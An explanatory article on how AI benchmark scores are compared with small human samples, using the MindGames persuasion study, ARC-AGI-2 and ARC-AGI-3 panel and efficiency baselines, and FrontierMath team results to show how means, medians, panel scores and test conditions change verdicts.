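# Comparing AI systems with small groups of people: split performance, sample sizes and fair baselines

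## How a human average can hide two groups: the MindGames experiment

Researchers often judge an AI system by giving it the same tasks as a group of people and comparing the scores. Most claims that a model has matched or passed human performance at some exam, puzzle or conversation rest on such comparisons. The group of people tends to be small because people have to be paid and get tired. An experiment may recruit a few dozen people, or about a hundred, and ask each for a handful of attempts, while a model can cheaply make hundreds.

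A *participant* is one person in the human experiment. An *item* is one puzzle, question or scenario for people and models to solve. A *trial* is one attempt by one participant or model at one item, so 20 people who each try five items produce 100 trials. The *human baseline* is the human result that a model's score is compared with, together with the procedure that produced it. That procedure covers whom the researchers recruited, what those people saw and earned, and how the researchers combined their attempts into a single number. The number is usually a mean, the share of all trials that succeeded.

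A mean is a reasonable summary of people who resemble one another, but when some participants nearly always succeed and others never do, it falls in between, at a level of skill that perhaps nobody in the group has. This happened in a 2025 experiment on persuasion.

### The game

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game called MindGames. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want, and most tests of it put the test-taker in the position of a spectator, who predicts what a character in a story will do next. MindGames makes the player change somebody's choice instead. (The name is not unique: the MindGames Organizer & Participation Teams (2026), in *MindGames*, describe an unrelated arena of several games for AI agents, and scores there are not scores on this task.)

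One player, the persuader, reads a short policy story, for example about the regulation of language models or the menu of a school canteen, with three proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three attributes, such as "development speed" and "public trust", so there are nine facts in all. The persuader sees all nine and is told which proposal to push. The other player, the target, starts with only five of the facts and has its own preferences. The persuader can send eight messages. After the eighth, the target chooses a proposal, and the persuader wins if it is the one the persuader was told to push. An item in this game is one story with one set of effects, preferences and missing facts.

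The target is a program that follows fixed rules. It scores each proposal by adding up the effects it is set to want and subtracting the unwanted ones, using only the facts it has, and favours the proposal with the highest total. It accepts every disclosed fact as true, and the game prevents persuaders from disclosing false ones. It reveals its information and preferences only when the persuader asks, and answers any other message with a stock reply about being a perfectly rational agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sorts the incoming messages into disclosures and questions, and the program does the rest by arithmetic.

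Moore and colleagues generated the games so that the persuader loses by saying nothing or by telling the target everything. In their example, the persuader wants A, and the target starts out favouring C. The target dislikes development speed and likes public trust. It does not know that A would slow development, that C would speed it up, or that B would slow development and raise public trust. To work out the effect of each disclosure, we can score each liked effect as +1 and each disliked one as −1, and assume that the facts the target already has put C at 1 and A and B at 0.

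| Facts the persuader discloses | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice) |
| A slows development; C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to praise A, criticize C and say nothing about B. Every item has this structure, with two facts that the persuader must disclose and two that would make the wrong proposal win if revealed.

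The experiment had two conditions. In REVEALED, the persuader's screen showed what the target knew and liked, so the persuader could work out the right pair of facts and win with a single message containing them. In HIDDEN, the screen didn't show this information, so the persuader had to realise that the target might know and want different things, ask about both, and only then choose what to disclose. Moore and colleagues regard HIDDEN as the real test of planning with a theory of mind. REVEALED required a similar amount of calculation but hardly any curiosity about the other player.

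### What random play would score

A *chance baseline* is the success rate expected from acting at random in the task. The target chooses among three proposals, but it starts on a wrong one and needs two particular facts to switch to the right one. A persuader who talks at random therefore succeeds much less often than the one time in three expected if the target chose at random.

Moore and colleagues calculate how much worse by supposing that the persuader discloses *n* facts, each drawn at random from the nine, with repeats allowed. Two facts are helpful and two are harmful. The target already knows the other five, so disclosing them changes nothing. The persuader wins by disclosing both helpful facts and neither harmful one.

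There are 9ⁿ possible sequences of draws, all equally likely. In 7ⁿ of them no harmful fact appears. Of those, 6ⁿ also lack a particular helpful fact, and 5ⁿ lack both. Subtracting the sequences that miss one helpful fact or the other, and adding back the ones that this counts twice, gives a probability of winning of

$$\frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}.$$

With two disclosures this comes to 2.5%. It rises to 7.5% at six disclosures (39,962 sequences out of 531,441) and falls to 4.9% at ten, because a persuader who discloses more is more likely to reveal both helpful facts but also more likely to reveal a harmful one. Moore and colleagues used the 7.5% peak, which favors random play, and rounded it up to 10% for their significance tests. Forbidding repeats raises the peak only slightly, to 10/126, or 7.9%.

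The 7.5% figure applies only to blind disclosure. A persuader using a crude rule of thumb, with no grasp of what the target wants, could conceivably beat it, so a score somewhat above 7.5% is weak evidence of theory of mind. A score near 7.5% is decent evidence that the persuader's choice of facts had little to do with the target.

### Results for people and models

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 human participants in the United States through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid volunteers for studies. Each person could play up to five games, all with different stories. They completed 3.2 on average, and after exclusions there were 202 trials in HIDDEN and 199 in REVEALED. They earned the equivalent of $15 an hour, plus $1 for each game they won.

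People won 29% of the HIDDEN games and 22% of the REVEALED ones, although REVEALED was the easier condition. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safer reading is that showing people the target's mind did not help them.

Three of the five models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, also gained little, winning 20% or less of the REVEALED games and scoring much the same in HIDDEN. The two "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, gained far more. The main one was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and was among the first of its kind. Across 200 trials in each condition, it won 78% in REVEALED and scored 11 points below people in HIDDEN (p = 0.006). Moore (2025), in a thread announcing the results, put its HIDDEN score at 18%, which agrees with the 11-point gap. One sentence in the paper gives the model's gain from HIDDEN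 to REVEALED as 68 points, but 78 minus 18 is 60. The 18% seems the better figure.

The transcripts partly explain the reversal. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the target knew and liked, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message in HIDDEN games, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people, so it had often committed itself before learning anything. People's success rate rose from zero after the first message to about 20% after the third and 29% after the eighth. The models did about as well after one message as after eight. They improved only in some variants of the game, which Moore and colleagues gave only to models and which pushed them harder to ask questions.

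A 2026 follow-up tested o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, on the same game. For comparison, it reused the original 124 participants' trials and collected no new human data. The newer model did worse than o1-preview, winning 6% of HIDDEN games and 65% of REVEALED ones.

| Player | Version or release date | HIDDEN | REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (124 participants) | – | 29% | 22% |
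| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | similar to o1-preview | about 70% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | similar to o1-preview | 20% or less |
| Llama 3.1 (405b and 8b) | July 2024 | similar to o1-preview | 20% or less |
| o3 | April 2025 | 6% | 65% |
| Random disclosure, at its best | – | 7.5% | 7.5% |

In HIDDEN, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and asked fewer questions than they did. Random play does best with about 5 disclosures, and o3's score was close to what random play would get.

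The follow-up also replaced the program with human targets, and human persuaders no longer led in HIDDEN. When targets played a role with likes and dislikes that the researchers had assigned, human persuaders won 34% of HIDDEN games and o3 won 51%. When targets kept their own opinions, human persuaders won 37% and o3 won 43%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and after heavy exclusions each percentage is based on only 23 to 57 games, so these results do not establish that o3 is the better persuader in HIDDEN. In REVEALED, o3 won significantly more often than people in both versions.

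Human targets are more accommodating than the program. They volunteer what they want without waiting for a question, and when two proposals look equally good, they may agree with the persuader, while the program keeps its original choice. The researchers applied the program's decision rule to the transcripts of the role-playing games and found that human persuaders would have won only 2% of the HIDDEN games instead of 34%. So the finding that people beat models at this task holds for a target that reveals what it wants only when asked, and for models up to April 2025.

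As of early December 2026, no MindGames results appear to have been published for any model later than o3. The nearest substitute is a different game, described in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026). Models and people had to plant true or false beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room, without conversation. GPT-5, from August 2025, succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, 40 people from Prolific who did 15 tasks each. The other five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and two small Claude models from 2024, 3 Haiku and 3.5 Haiku.

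That result makes it quite plausible that newer models would do better at MindGames too, but the evidence is indirect. The characters in Slater and colleagues' game have no hidden wishes to ask about, and o1-preview and o3 did poorly at asking in MindGames. The human baselines also differ, because Slater and colleagues admitted only people who had first passed two simple versions of the task, which removes many of those who would otherwise have scored zero.

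### People at zero and people at five out of five

MindGames had no such entry test. Moore and colleagues describe the distribution of participants' individual success rates as *bimodal*, meaning it has two separate peaks rather than a cluster around the 29% average. Some participants never persuaded the target, even with five chances, while others won every game they played.

The two ends of such a plot are the test's *floor* and *ceiling*, the lowest and highest scores it allows. Participants at the same end may differ in ability, but their scores don't show it. Someone who asked all the right questions but disclosed one fact too many in every game has zero wins, the same as someone who never understood that the target was missing any facts. At the ceiling, people who found the game hard and people who found it trivial all have five wins out of five.

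The bonus payments illustrate the problem. Participants received $1 per win, so each bonus was a whole number of dollars from zero to five. The average bonus was 82 cents, an amount that no participant received. This average is about what the success rates imply, since participants won roughly a quarter of their games and played an average of 3.2 each.

In the plain-language summary that accompanies their code, *Mind Games*, the researchers remark that some participants did really well while a large number seemed to drag the mean down. The paper suggests two reasons why so many people failed. One is working memory. A persuader may have to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information and revise them as the target replies, which is a lot to hold in mind during a chat. A reasoning model has no comparable difficulty because it can write everything out before each message. This would also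 help explain why o1-preview did so much better than people when the game supplied all the information.

The other suggestion, which Moore and colleagues call only an intuition, is that participants had trouble fully reading and understanding the instructions. Some people began to win straight after their first game, as one would expect if they had learned the rules by playing. But the same pattern would fit someone who understood the rules from the start and needed one game to find a strategy.

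The meaning of the 29% depends on which explanation is correct. If the zeros come from overloaded memory, they should count as part of the result, because the task is hard and many adults cannot do it under these conditions. If they come from participants on modest hourly pay skimming the instructions, the 29% partly measures attention, and a statement such as "humans outperform o1-preview" understates what people can do once they understand the game. Both explanations may well be partly true, and we can't tell from the success rates alone how much each contributes.

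The split may also be less clean than it looks. With about three trials each, some people would score zero and a few would get a perfect score by luck alone, so the two peaks in the plot do not show how many participants had no real chance of winning.

### Why a mean can describe nobody

Some invented numbers make the consequences easier to follow. Suppose that 36% of people win 80% of their games and that the other 64% never win. The mean is

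$$0.36 \times 0.80 + 0.64 \times 0 = 0.288,$$

or 29%, the same as the human score in HIDDEN. In a group of 124, that would be 45 people who are good at the game and 79 who cannot play it. Not one of them has a success rate anywhere near 29%.

A model that wins half its games would beat the human mean by 21 points, so it would be fair to report that it scores well above the human average. But it would do better than the 64% of people who never win and worse than the 36% who usually do. Replacing a competent persuader with this model would therefore be a mistake, and you couldn't tell that from the mean alone.

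A model can also score below the human average and still outperform most people. In HIDDEN, o1-preview won 18% of its games, 11 points below the human average. In the invented group, a model with that score would do better than 64% of people, the same 64% as the model that wins half its games. Although the two models' scores are 32 points apart and on opposite sides of the human average, both fall between the scores of the good players and those of everyone else.

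How much the mean conceals depends on how the group is made up, and a mean of 29% is compatible with very different groups:

| Make-up of the group (mean 29% in every case) | Share of people outperformed by a model that wins 18% | Share outperformed by a model that wins 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wins 29% of the time | 0% | 100% |
| Half win 58% of the time, half never win | 50% | 50% |
| 36% win 80% of the time, 64% never win | 64% | 64% |
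| 29% always win, 71% never win | 71% | 71% |

Most readers want to know whether the model is better than people. Comparing it with the mean answers that question only in the top row, where everyone scores 29% and a model that crosses that mark goes from below everybody to above everybody. In the other rows, nobody scores 29%, so crossing it doesn't move the model past anyone. The important comparison in those rows is with the successful group's score, which is 58%, 80% or 100%.

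If a share *p* of people succeed at a rate *r* and the rest never succeed, the mean is *p* × *r*. Any model that scores above zero and below *r* outperforms a share 1 − *p* of the group, whether it scores above or below the mean. In real groups, some people score between the two peaks, so a model outperforms more people as its score rises. But the fewer people there are near the mean, the less we learn from a model crossing it.

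The mean still has one straightforward use, which is to estimate how often a randomly chosen person from the same pool succeeds in a game. The 29% is therefore the right figure for someone who plans to hire people at random for one game each, with no chance to see how they do. But an employer who could try out ten people and keep the best two would be choosing from the upper peak, and would need to know where that peak is.

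In the REVEALED condition, people won 22% of the time on average and o1-preview won 78%. Even with a gap this large, how the model compares with individual people depends on how the human wins were distributed. If all the wins came from people who succeed 80% of the time, those people would make up 27.5% of participants, and o1-preview would be slightly worse than each of them. If the wins came instead from people who succeed about 40% of the time, about 55% of participants would have some skill at the game, and o1-preview would be far better than all of them.

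## Stating the claim: which people, and which number stands for them

For MindGames, Moore and colleagues recruited paid online volunteers and summarised their results with a mean. Both choices were ordinary, but a different group, or a different summary of the same group, might have changed whether o1-preview scored above or below humans. Nobody can test the claim that a model is "better than humans" without knowing which humans are meant and which number represents them.

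Researchers should decide which people to compare the AI system with, and which number represents them, before collecting any data. There will usually be several defensible choices, and researchers who have already seen the results will find it hard not to prefer the one that gives the most striking finding.

### Which people

An AI system can be compared with the general public, people with some training in the task, or experts. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, show how much the scores of such groups can differ. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition around these puzzles, two people tried the private evaluation tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and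 scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that workers recruited over the internet averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks.

The difference between the two sets of tasks doesn't explain the gap, because the public set is generally easier (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). The people and their working conditions must account for most of it. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a third set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 88% with a much larger computing budget. Both scores are above the average internet worker's and below those of both private testers, so the claim that o3 beat humans at ARC was true only when the humans were average internet workers.

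The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the claim. A company that wants to replace its negotiators should compare the model with negotiators, while a claim about how common an ability is requires a comparison with the general public. People can also be more or less trained. Slater and colleagues' entry test limited the baseline to people who understand the rules, a narrower group than people in general.

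Changing the group can also change what a test measures. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built the 200 grid puzzles in *ARCANA* around real-world ideas such as buoyancy, melting ice and the motion of planets, and tested them on undergraduates. They warn that a low score from a child, or from someone who never learned the relevant physics, may reflect missing knowledge rather than weak analogical reasoning. Only one of the six students who tried a puzzle about Kepler's second law (a line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times) solved it.

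Two proposals from 2026 try to settle permanently which people AI systems should be compared with. The first, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes testing people and AI systems on the same tasks for each, under the same conditions. Its human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the United States). The team wants a broad sample, but limits it to these adults because it also wants to know how systems will cope with real-world situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and growing up.

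The system's result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. On this view, a system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half the sample in each, and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

This is clearly better than comparing a model with whoever was available. But it leaves out every adult who didn't finish secondary school, so its "median human" is more capable at many tasks than the median adult. Anyone applying it must also decide whether the sample should represent one country or the whole world. The upper percentiles are expensive to measure, because even in a sample of 100 people, the 99th percentile depends on the best one or two. The percentage of people outperformed also doesn't measure the margin. In the invented MindGames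 group, a developer could raise a model's success rate from 18% to 50% without changing that percentage.

The second proposal takes in everybody. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to express the difficulty of an item by the probability *p* that a randomly chosen person from today's world population would get it right. The item's level is

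$$L = -\log_B p,$$

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. Models and people could then share a scale across many different tests.

*p* is hard to find because nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate it. The model receives the item, the success rate of the people who took it, and descriptions of those people and of the world population, and returns a percentage. It has to allow for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting, language and cognitive decline.

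To check the method, the researchers gave models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the success rate of the full sample, which was already known. On ICAR, a set of public-domain reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. The subgroup's unadjusted rate was off by about 7 points, so the models helped. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83, which suggests that the models made the estimates worse on TIMSS.

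These checks extrapolate from part of a sample to the whole of that sample. Extrapolating to the world population is a much larger step, and nobody has checked it. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models making the estimates have Western and English-speaking biases, and that their errors grow with cultural distance. It is also uncomfortable to judge language models against language models' guesses about people. On the social cognition scale, which a game like MindGames would need, items rated as more demanding came out as easier for people, probably because there were too few items. For now, the idea seems more useful as a reminder of how narrow most baselines are than as a baseline itself.

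### Ten people, one model and several verdicts

Once the group is fixed, researchers have to reduce its results to a number. Suppose ten people each attempt the same ten puzzles once, and solve 9, 9, 8, 6, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 of them. Listed by puzzle, the number of solvers is 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1. Both lists add up to 38 correct answers out of 100. The model also attempts each puzzle once, and solves five.

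| Number that stands for the ten people | Value | Model at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38% | 12 points ahead |
| Median | 25% | 25 points ahead |
| Upper quartile (median of the top five people) | 80% | 30 points behind |
| Best performer | 90% | 40 points behind |
| Vote, more than half must give the right answer | 20% | 30 points ahead |
| Vote, most common answer wins (all wrong answers differ) | 80% | 30 points behind |
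| Panel score, at least two people solve the puzzle | 80% | 30 points behind |
| Panel score, at least one person solves it | 100% | 50 points behind |

A *panel score* counts an item as solved if at least a set number of people in a group solved it. Depending on the row, the model is anywhere from 30 points ahead of "humans" to 50 points behind them, even though all the rows are based on the same answers. Researchers who choose the row after seeing the table can therefore reach almost any conclusion they want.

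The model outperforms 60% of the people. This percentage is a fair description, but it can't be subtracted from the model's score. The same is true of the share of people who can do the task at all, which also depends on the threshold chosen. Seven of the ten solved at least one puzzle, but only four solved at least half. The model passes both thresholds, so in this case it can do something that many people can't, though four of the ten can.

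Researchers sometimes use the median because a few extreme scores have little effect on it. In a split group, however, the median reflects only the larger subgroup. In the invented MindGames group, where 64% of people never win, the median person wins 0% of the time, so a model that wins one game in a hundred does better than the median human. If 51% of the group were good players, the median would be 80%.

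Votes need a precise rule even more than the other summaries do. Suppose four people in a group of ten answer correctly. The group fails if more than half must be right, but it succeeds if the most common answer wins and the other six each made a different mistake. The second rule gives groups an advantage on puzzles with many possible wrong answers, such as coloured grids, but not on yes-or-no questions, where all the wrong answers are the same.

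The best performer looks like the natural choice for a claim that a model is beyond human reach, but with few trials per person the top score is partly luck. Imagine ten equally good people who each succeed half the time, with five trials each. The chance that at least one of them scores 80% or more is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{26}{32}\right)^{10} = 87\%,$$

because each person has a 6 in 32 chance of getting four or five right. With 100 such people, somebody will almost certainly (96%) have a perfect score, and the "best human" will appear to be twice as good as anyone really is. With ten people and 20 trials each, the chance that anyone reaches 80% falls to 6%. The size of the group matters as well as the number of trials, so best performers from studies of different sizes aren't comparable.

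Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Another remedy is to find the top people with one set of items and measure them with a fresh set. Their scores on the fresh set will usually be lower and closer to what they can actually do.

### The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2

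ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, came out in March 2025 and was meant to be harder for people too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, listed a "human panel" at 100% on its leaderboard, next to the models, compared with a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1. The 98% was the score of one person who attempted all the tasks, while the 100% was a panel score. A reader who missed this difference could easily conclude that the new puzzles were slightly easier for people, especially as the launch announcement (ARC Prize, 2025) described them as keeping "the same relative ease for humans".

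A task could enter ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* gives an average of about nine or ten people trying each task. Tasks that didn't meet the requirement were dropped or never used, so the panel was bound to score 100%. The same filter would remove the last two puzzles from the invented example above, which would raise the panel score from 80% to 100% and the mean from 38% to 45% without any change in people's ability.

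The screening rule also did not always require people to complete a whole task. About a third of the tested tasks had more than one grid, and Chollet and colleagues accepted a task if at least two people solved *one or more* of its grids, whereas models get credit only for completing every grid. But two independent testers later completed every task in the evaluation sets, so it is unlikely that many of these tasks are unsolvable.

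How well did individuals do? Chollet and colleagues give several answers. They tested 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at individual grids and got 62% of them right. That figure includes candidate tasks that never made it into the benchmark. For the selected tasks they report 66% of attempted grids, or 75% if the results are aggregated by task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the page that accompanies the public data, also has an average of 66% for the public evaluation tasks, and Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* has 60%. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress.)

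A lower estimate has circulated for the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to rank commercial models. A chart in the technical paper shows how many people solved the tasks in each set, and the average for the semi-private set appears to be about 4.8 people per task. Dividing by nine people gives 53% and dividing by ten gives 48%, so the estimate is stated as "53% or lower".

Such a low figure doesn't fit well with the rest of the paper. Chollet and colleagues matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, so if people averaged 66% on the public tasks, they should have done about as well on the semi-private ones. The low figure may come from dividing by too many people. Chollet and colleagues put the number of people per task at between 2 and 10, and if an average of 7.3 people attempted each semi-private task, 4.8 solvers would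 be 66%. The average person's score is therefore probably between one half and two thirds, and it can be calculated more exactly from the individual attempts, which ARC Prize has released.

Even this average reflects more than ability. Participants earned $5 for each task they solved in a 90-minute session, so they could sometimes earn more by abandoning a hard task and trying the next. The abandoned task still counted as an attempt if they had looked at it for more than five seconds.

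A model that scores 60% looks 40 points short of human performance compared with the panel, but it is roughly level with the average person who took the test.

A two-person rule also lets in tasks that few people can solve. If one person in nine can solve a task, and nine people chosen at random try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^9 - 9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} \cdot \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^8 = 1 - 0.346 - 0.390 = 0.264.$$

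So about 26% of such tasks would pass. The same calculation for other tasks gives:

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance that at least two of nine solve it | Chance that at least one of nine solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 7% | 37% |
| 1 in 9 | 26% | 65% |
| 1 in 5 | 56% | 87% |
| 1 in 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | more than 99% |

The rule guarantees that some people can solve a task, as ARC Prize intended, but not that most people will find it easy. It also inflates the human average when the same attempts are used both to select the tasks and to measure human performance. If each person has a one-in-nine chance of solving a task, the tasks that pass will average 2.3 solvers among the original nine people, but only one in a new group of nine.

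### Panels of people and repeated attempts by models

Models have their own version of the panel score. *pass@k* counts an item as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt at an item succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

The right-hand column of the table above uses this formula with *k* = 9. A panel score that requires only one solver out of nine is the human counterpart of pass@9, and requiring two is somewhat stricter.

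ARC Prize presented its two-attempt limit as matching the rules for AI, and a person and a model do each get two guesses per grid. But a panel of nine people gets up to 18 guesses and earns the point if at least two of them succeed. The like-for-like comparison for a model with two guesses is the average result of individual people with two guesses each. A human panel should be compared with a model that also has many attempts, or with several different models pooled together.

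*H-ARC* shows how much higher people score when their results are pooled. Of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, 790 (99%) were solved by at least one person within three attempts, while individuals averaged 76.2% on the training half and 64.2% on the evaluation half. In ARCANA, the students averaged 58%, but 93.5% of the puzzles were each solved by at least two people. The best model in ARCANA, GPT-5.2, solved 48%, which is 10 points below the student average and about 45 points below the pooled score.

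Chen and colleagues gave each student one attempt but gave the model 12, spread over different prompts and formats, and counted a puzzle as solved if any of the 12 succeeded. This favours the model in the comparison with the average student, and the 10-point gap would probably be wider if the model also had only one attempt. It is less clear which side has the advantage in the comparison with the panel, since at least six students tried each puzzle.

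A second attempt by the same model adds less than an attempt by a different person. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems twice and solved six each time. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved on each run, the two runs together should have solved about 11 different problems. They solved eight, because both runs solved the same four. A model, like a person, tends to succeed and fail on the same items when it tries again, whereas two people may know different things.

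In another Epoch AI experiment, described in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts met at MIT, formed eight teams of four or five, and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. The teams were compared with OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, at a medium setting.

| Unit of comparison | Problems solved (of 23) | Share |
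|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| All teams pooled (at least one solved it) | 8 | 35% |

The competition scored teams, not individuals, so it can't support the claim that o4-mini beats "a mathematician". It supports a claim about teams, but there were only eight, and the model beat the average team by less than one problem.

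Epoch AI compares the pooled score to pass@8 and notes that o4-mini had only one attempt, though pooling helped less than it might have because the teams' roughly 35 correct answers fell on just eight problems. The average team, on the other hand, probably did worse than a well-chosen one would have, since none of the eight teams had an expert in all four of the test's advanced subjects. Epoch AI puts the human level for these 23 problems at 20–30%.

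Epoch AI then tried to extend the result to the full FrontierMath benchmark, which has a different mix of easy and hard problems. Reweighting by difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same reweighting predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. The adjusted human figures therefore deserve little weight, and a human baseline applies only to the items people were tested on.

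### How ARC-AGI-3 moved its baseline

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. Players get no instructions and have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that about ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. A game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so "humans can solve 100%" again describes the combined results of a panel.

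Models receive a score for efficiency instead. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, and zero if it doesn't complete it. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the total is an average over games.

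When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the human baseline *h* was the second-best result among the first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that this choice was meant to exclude one outlier while keeping a realistic standard of competent play. The leading models all scored below 1%, but The Decoder warned that this was not on the same scale as the human "100%". The human figure meant that at least one person could finish each game, while the models' scores measured squared efficiency relative to a player near the top of the group.

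ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the revision to April 14, 2026. The baseline became the median player on each level, counting only those who completed it, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. If there are two middle players, the slower one sets the baseline, so with four finishers it is the third-fastest. (In the paper's formula the cap comes before the squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both make 115% the maximum.)

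ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which option kept the shortest route open, so a baseline near the top rewarded luck. The old cap also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would score below 100% overall, however easily they beat it on the others.

Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 24 actions and the new one would be 30.

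| Player | Score with the second-best baseline | Score with the median baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 20 actions | 100% | 115% |
| Finishes in 24 | 100% | 115% |
| Finishes in 30 | 64% | 100% |
| Finishes in 40 | 36% | 56% |
| Finishes in 60 | 16% | 25% |
| The five who don't finish | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of all ten | 32% | 41% |

A model that needed 40 actions would go from 36% to 56% without playing any better. ARC Prize described the overall effect on scores as marginal, about half a percentage point. That was true in April, when models scored well under 1% and even a large proportional increase added very little. For a model close to human level, the same change could add 20 points or more.

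The revision doesn't change the baseline on levels that only two or three people finished, because the median under ARC Prize's rule is then the second-best player. No more than three people finished 5 of the 25 public games, so the final levels of those games, which carry the most weight, would keep the old baseline if it comes from those plays.

The last row of the table is close to the critics' main complaint. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum post written after the revision, momom2 objected that humans score 100% only because the baseline defines them that way, with no analysis of how the average person would do. momom2's rough estimate for the average person, read off the published graphs with help from an AI model, is 40–80%. momom2 also saw no good reason to square the ratio, which makes a model that is somewhat slower than people look much worse.

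The designers' answer to the second point was that a plain ratio would still give half marks to a system that needs twice as many actions as a person, and they wanted to separate systems that understand a game from those that try everything. Chollet had defended even the original baseline as well short of optimal play and within reach of most people. There is also a case for a demanding standard, since chess computers made history by beating the world champion, long after they could beat hobbyists.

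The squared ratio seems defensible as a way to rank models, but the critics are right that it makes "100%" a poor name for human performance, because most people who took the test would not reach it. AI GameStore, another benchmark of games, comes closer to what readers are likely to assume. Its human reference of 100 is the median score among everyone who played a game, according to *VISTA* (2026).

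The choice of baseline mattered more once a model approached it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The article's summary calls the baseline "the median tested human", but on a level that most testers failed, the median tester has no action count. The result supports the claim that Astra needs fewer actions than the typical person who completes a level. Given the large margin, Astra would probably also beat the old second-best baseline on many levels.

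Astra's overall score depended more on the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, available actions and memory between steps. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps.

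## Giving people and models the same test

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize changed the software around it, though the games and the model stayed the same. People's scores also change with the way researchers test them. If researchers test people and models under different conditions, those conditions may account for some or all of the difference in scores.

Researchers should match the following ten conditions, or at least declare how they differed.

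| Condition | A common mismatch | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The model met the items, or close copies, in training | Model |
| Instructions | People get an explanation of the task, the model gets only the question | People |
| Worked examples | Only one side sees solved examples | The side that sees them |
| Practice | People play several rounds and learn from them, the model starts afresh each time | People |
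| Time | People face a deadline or get tired | Model |
| Tools | Only one side can search the web or run code | The side with the tools |
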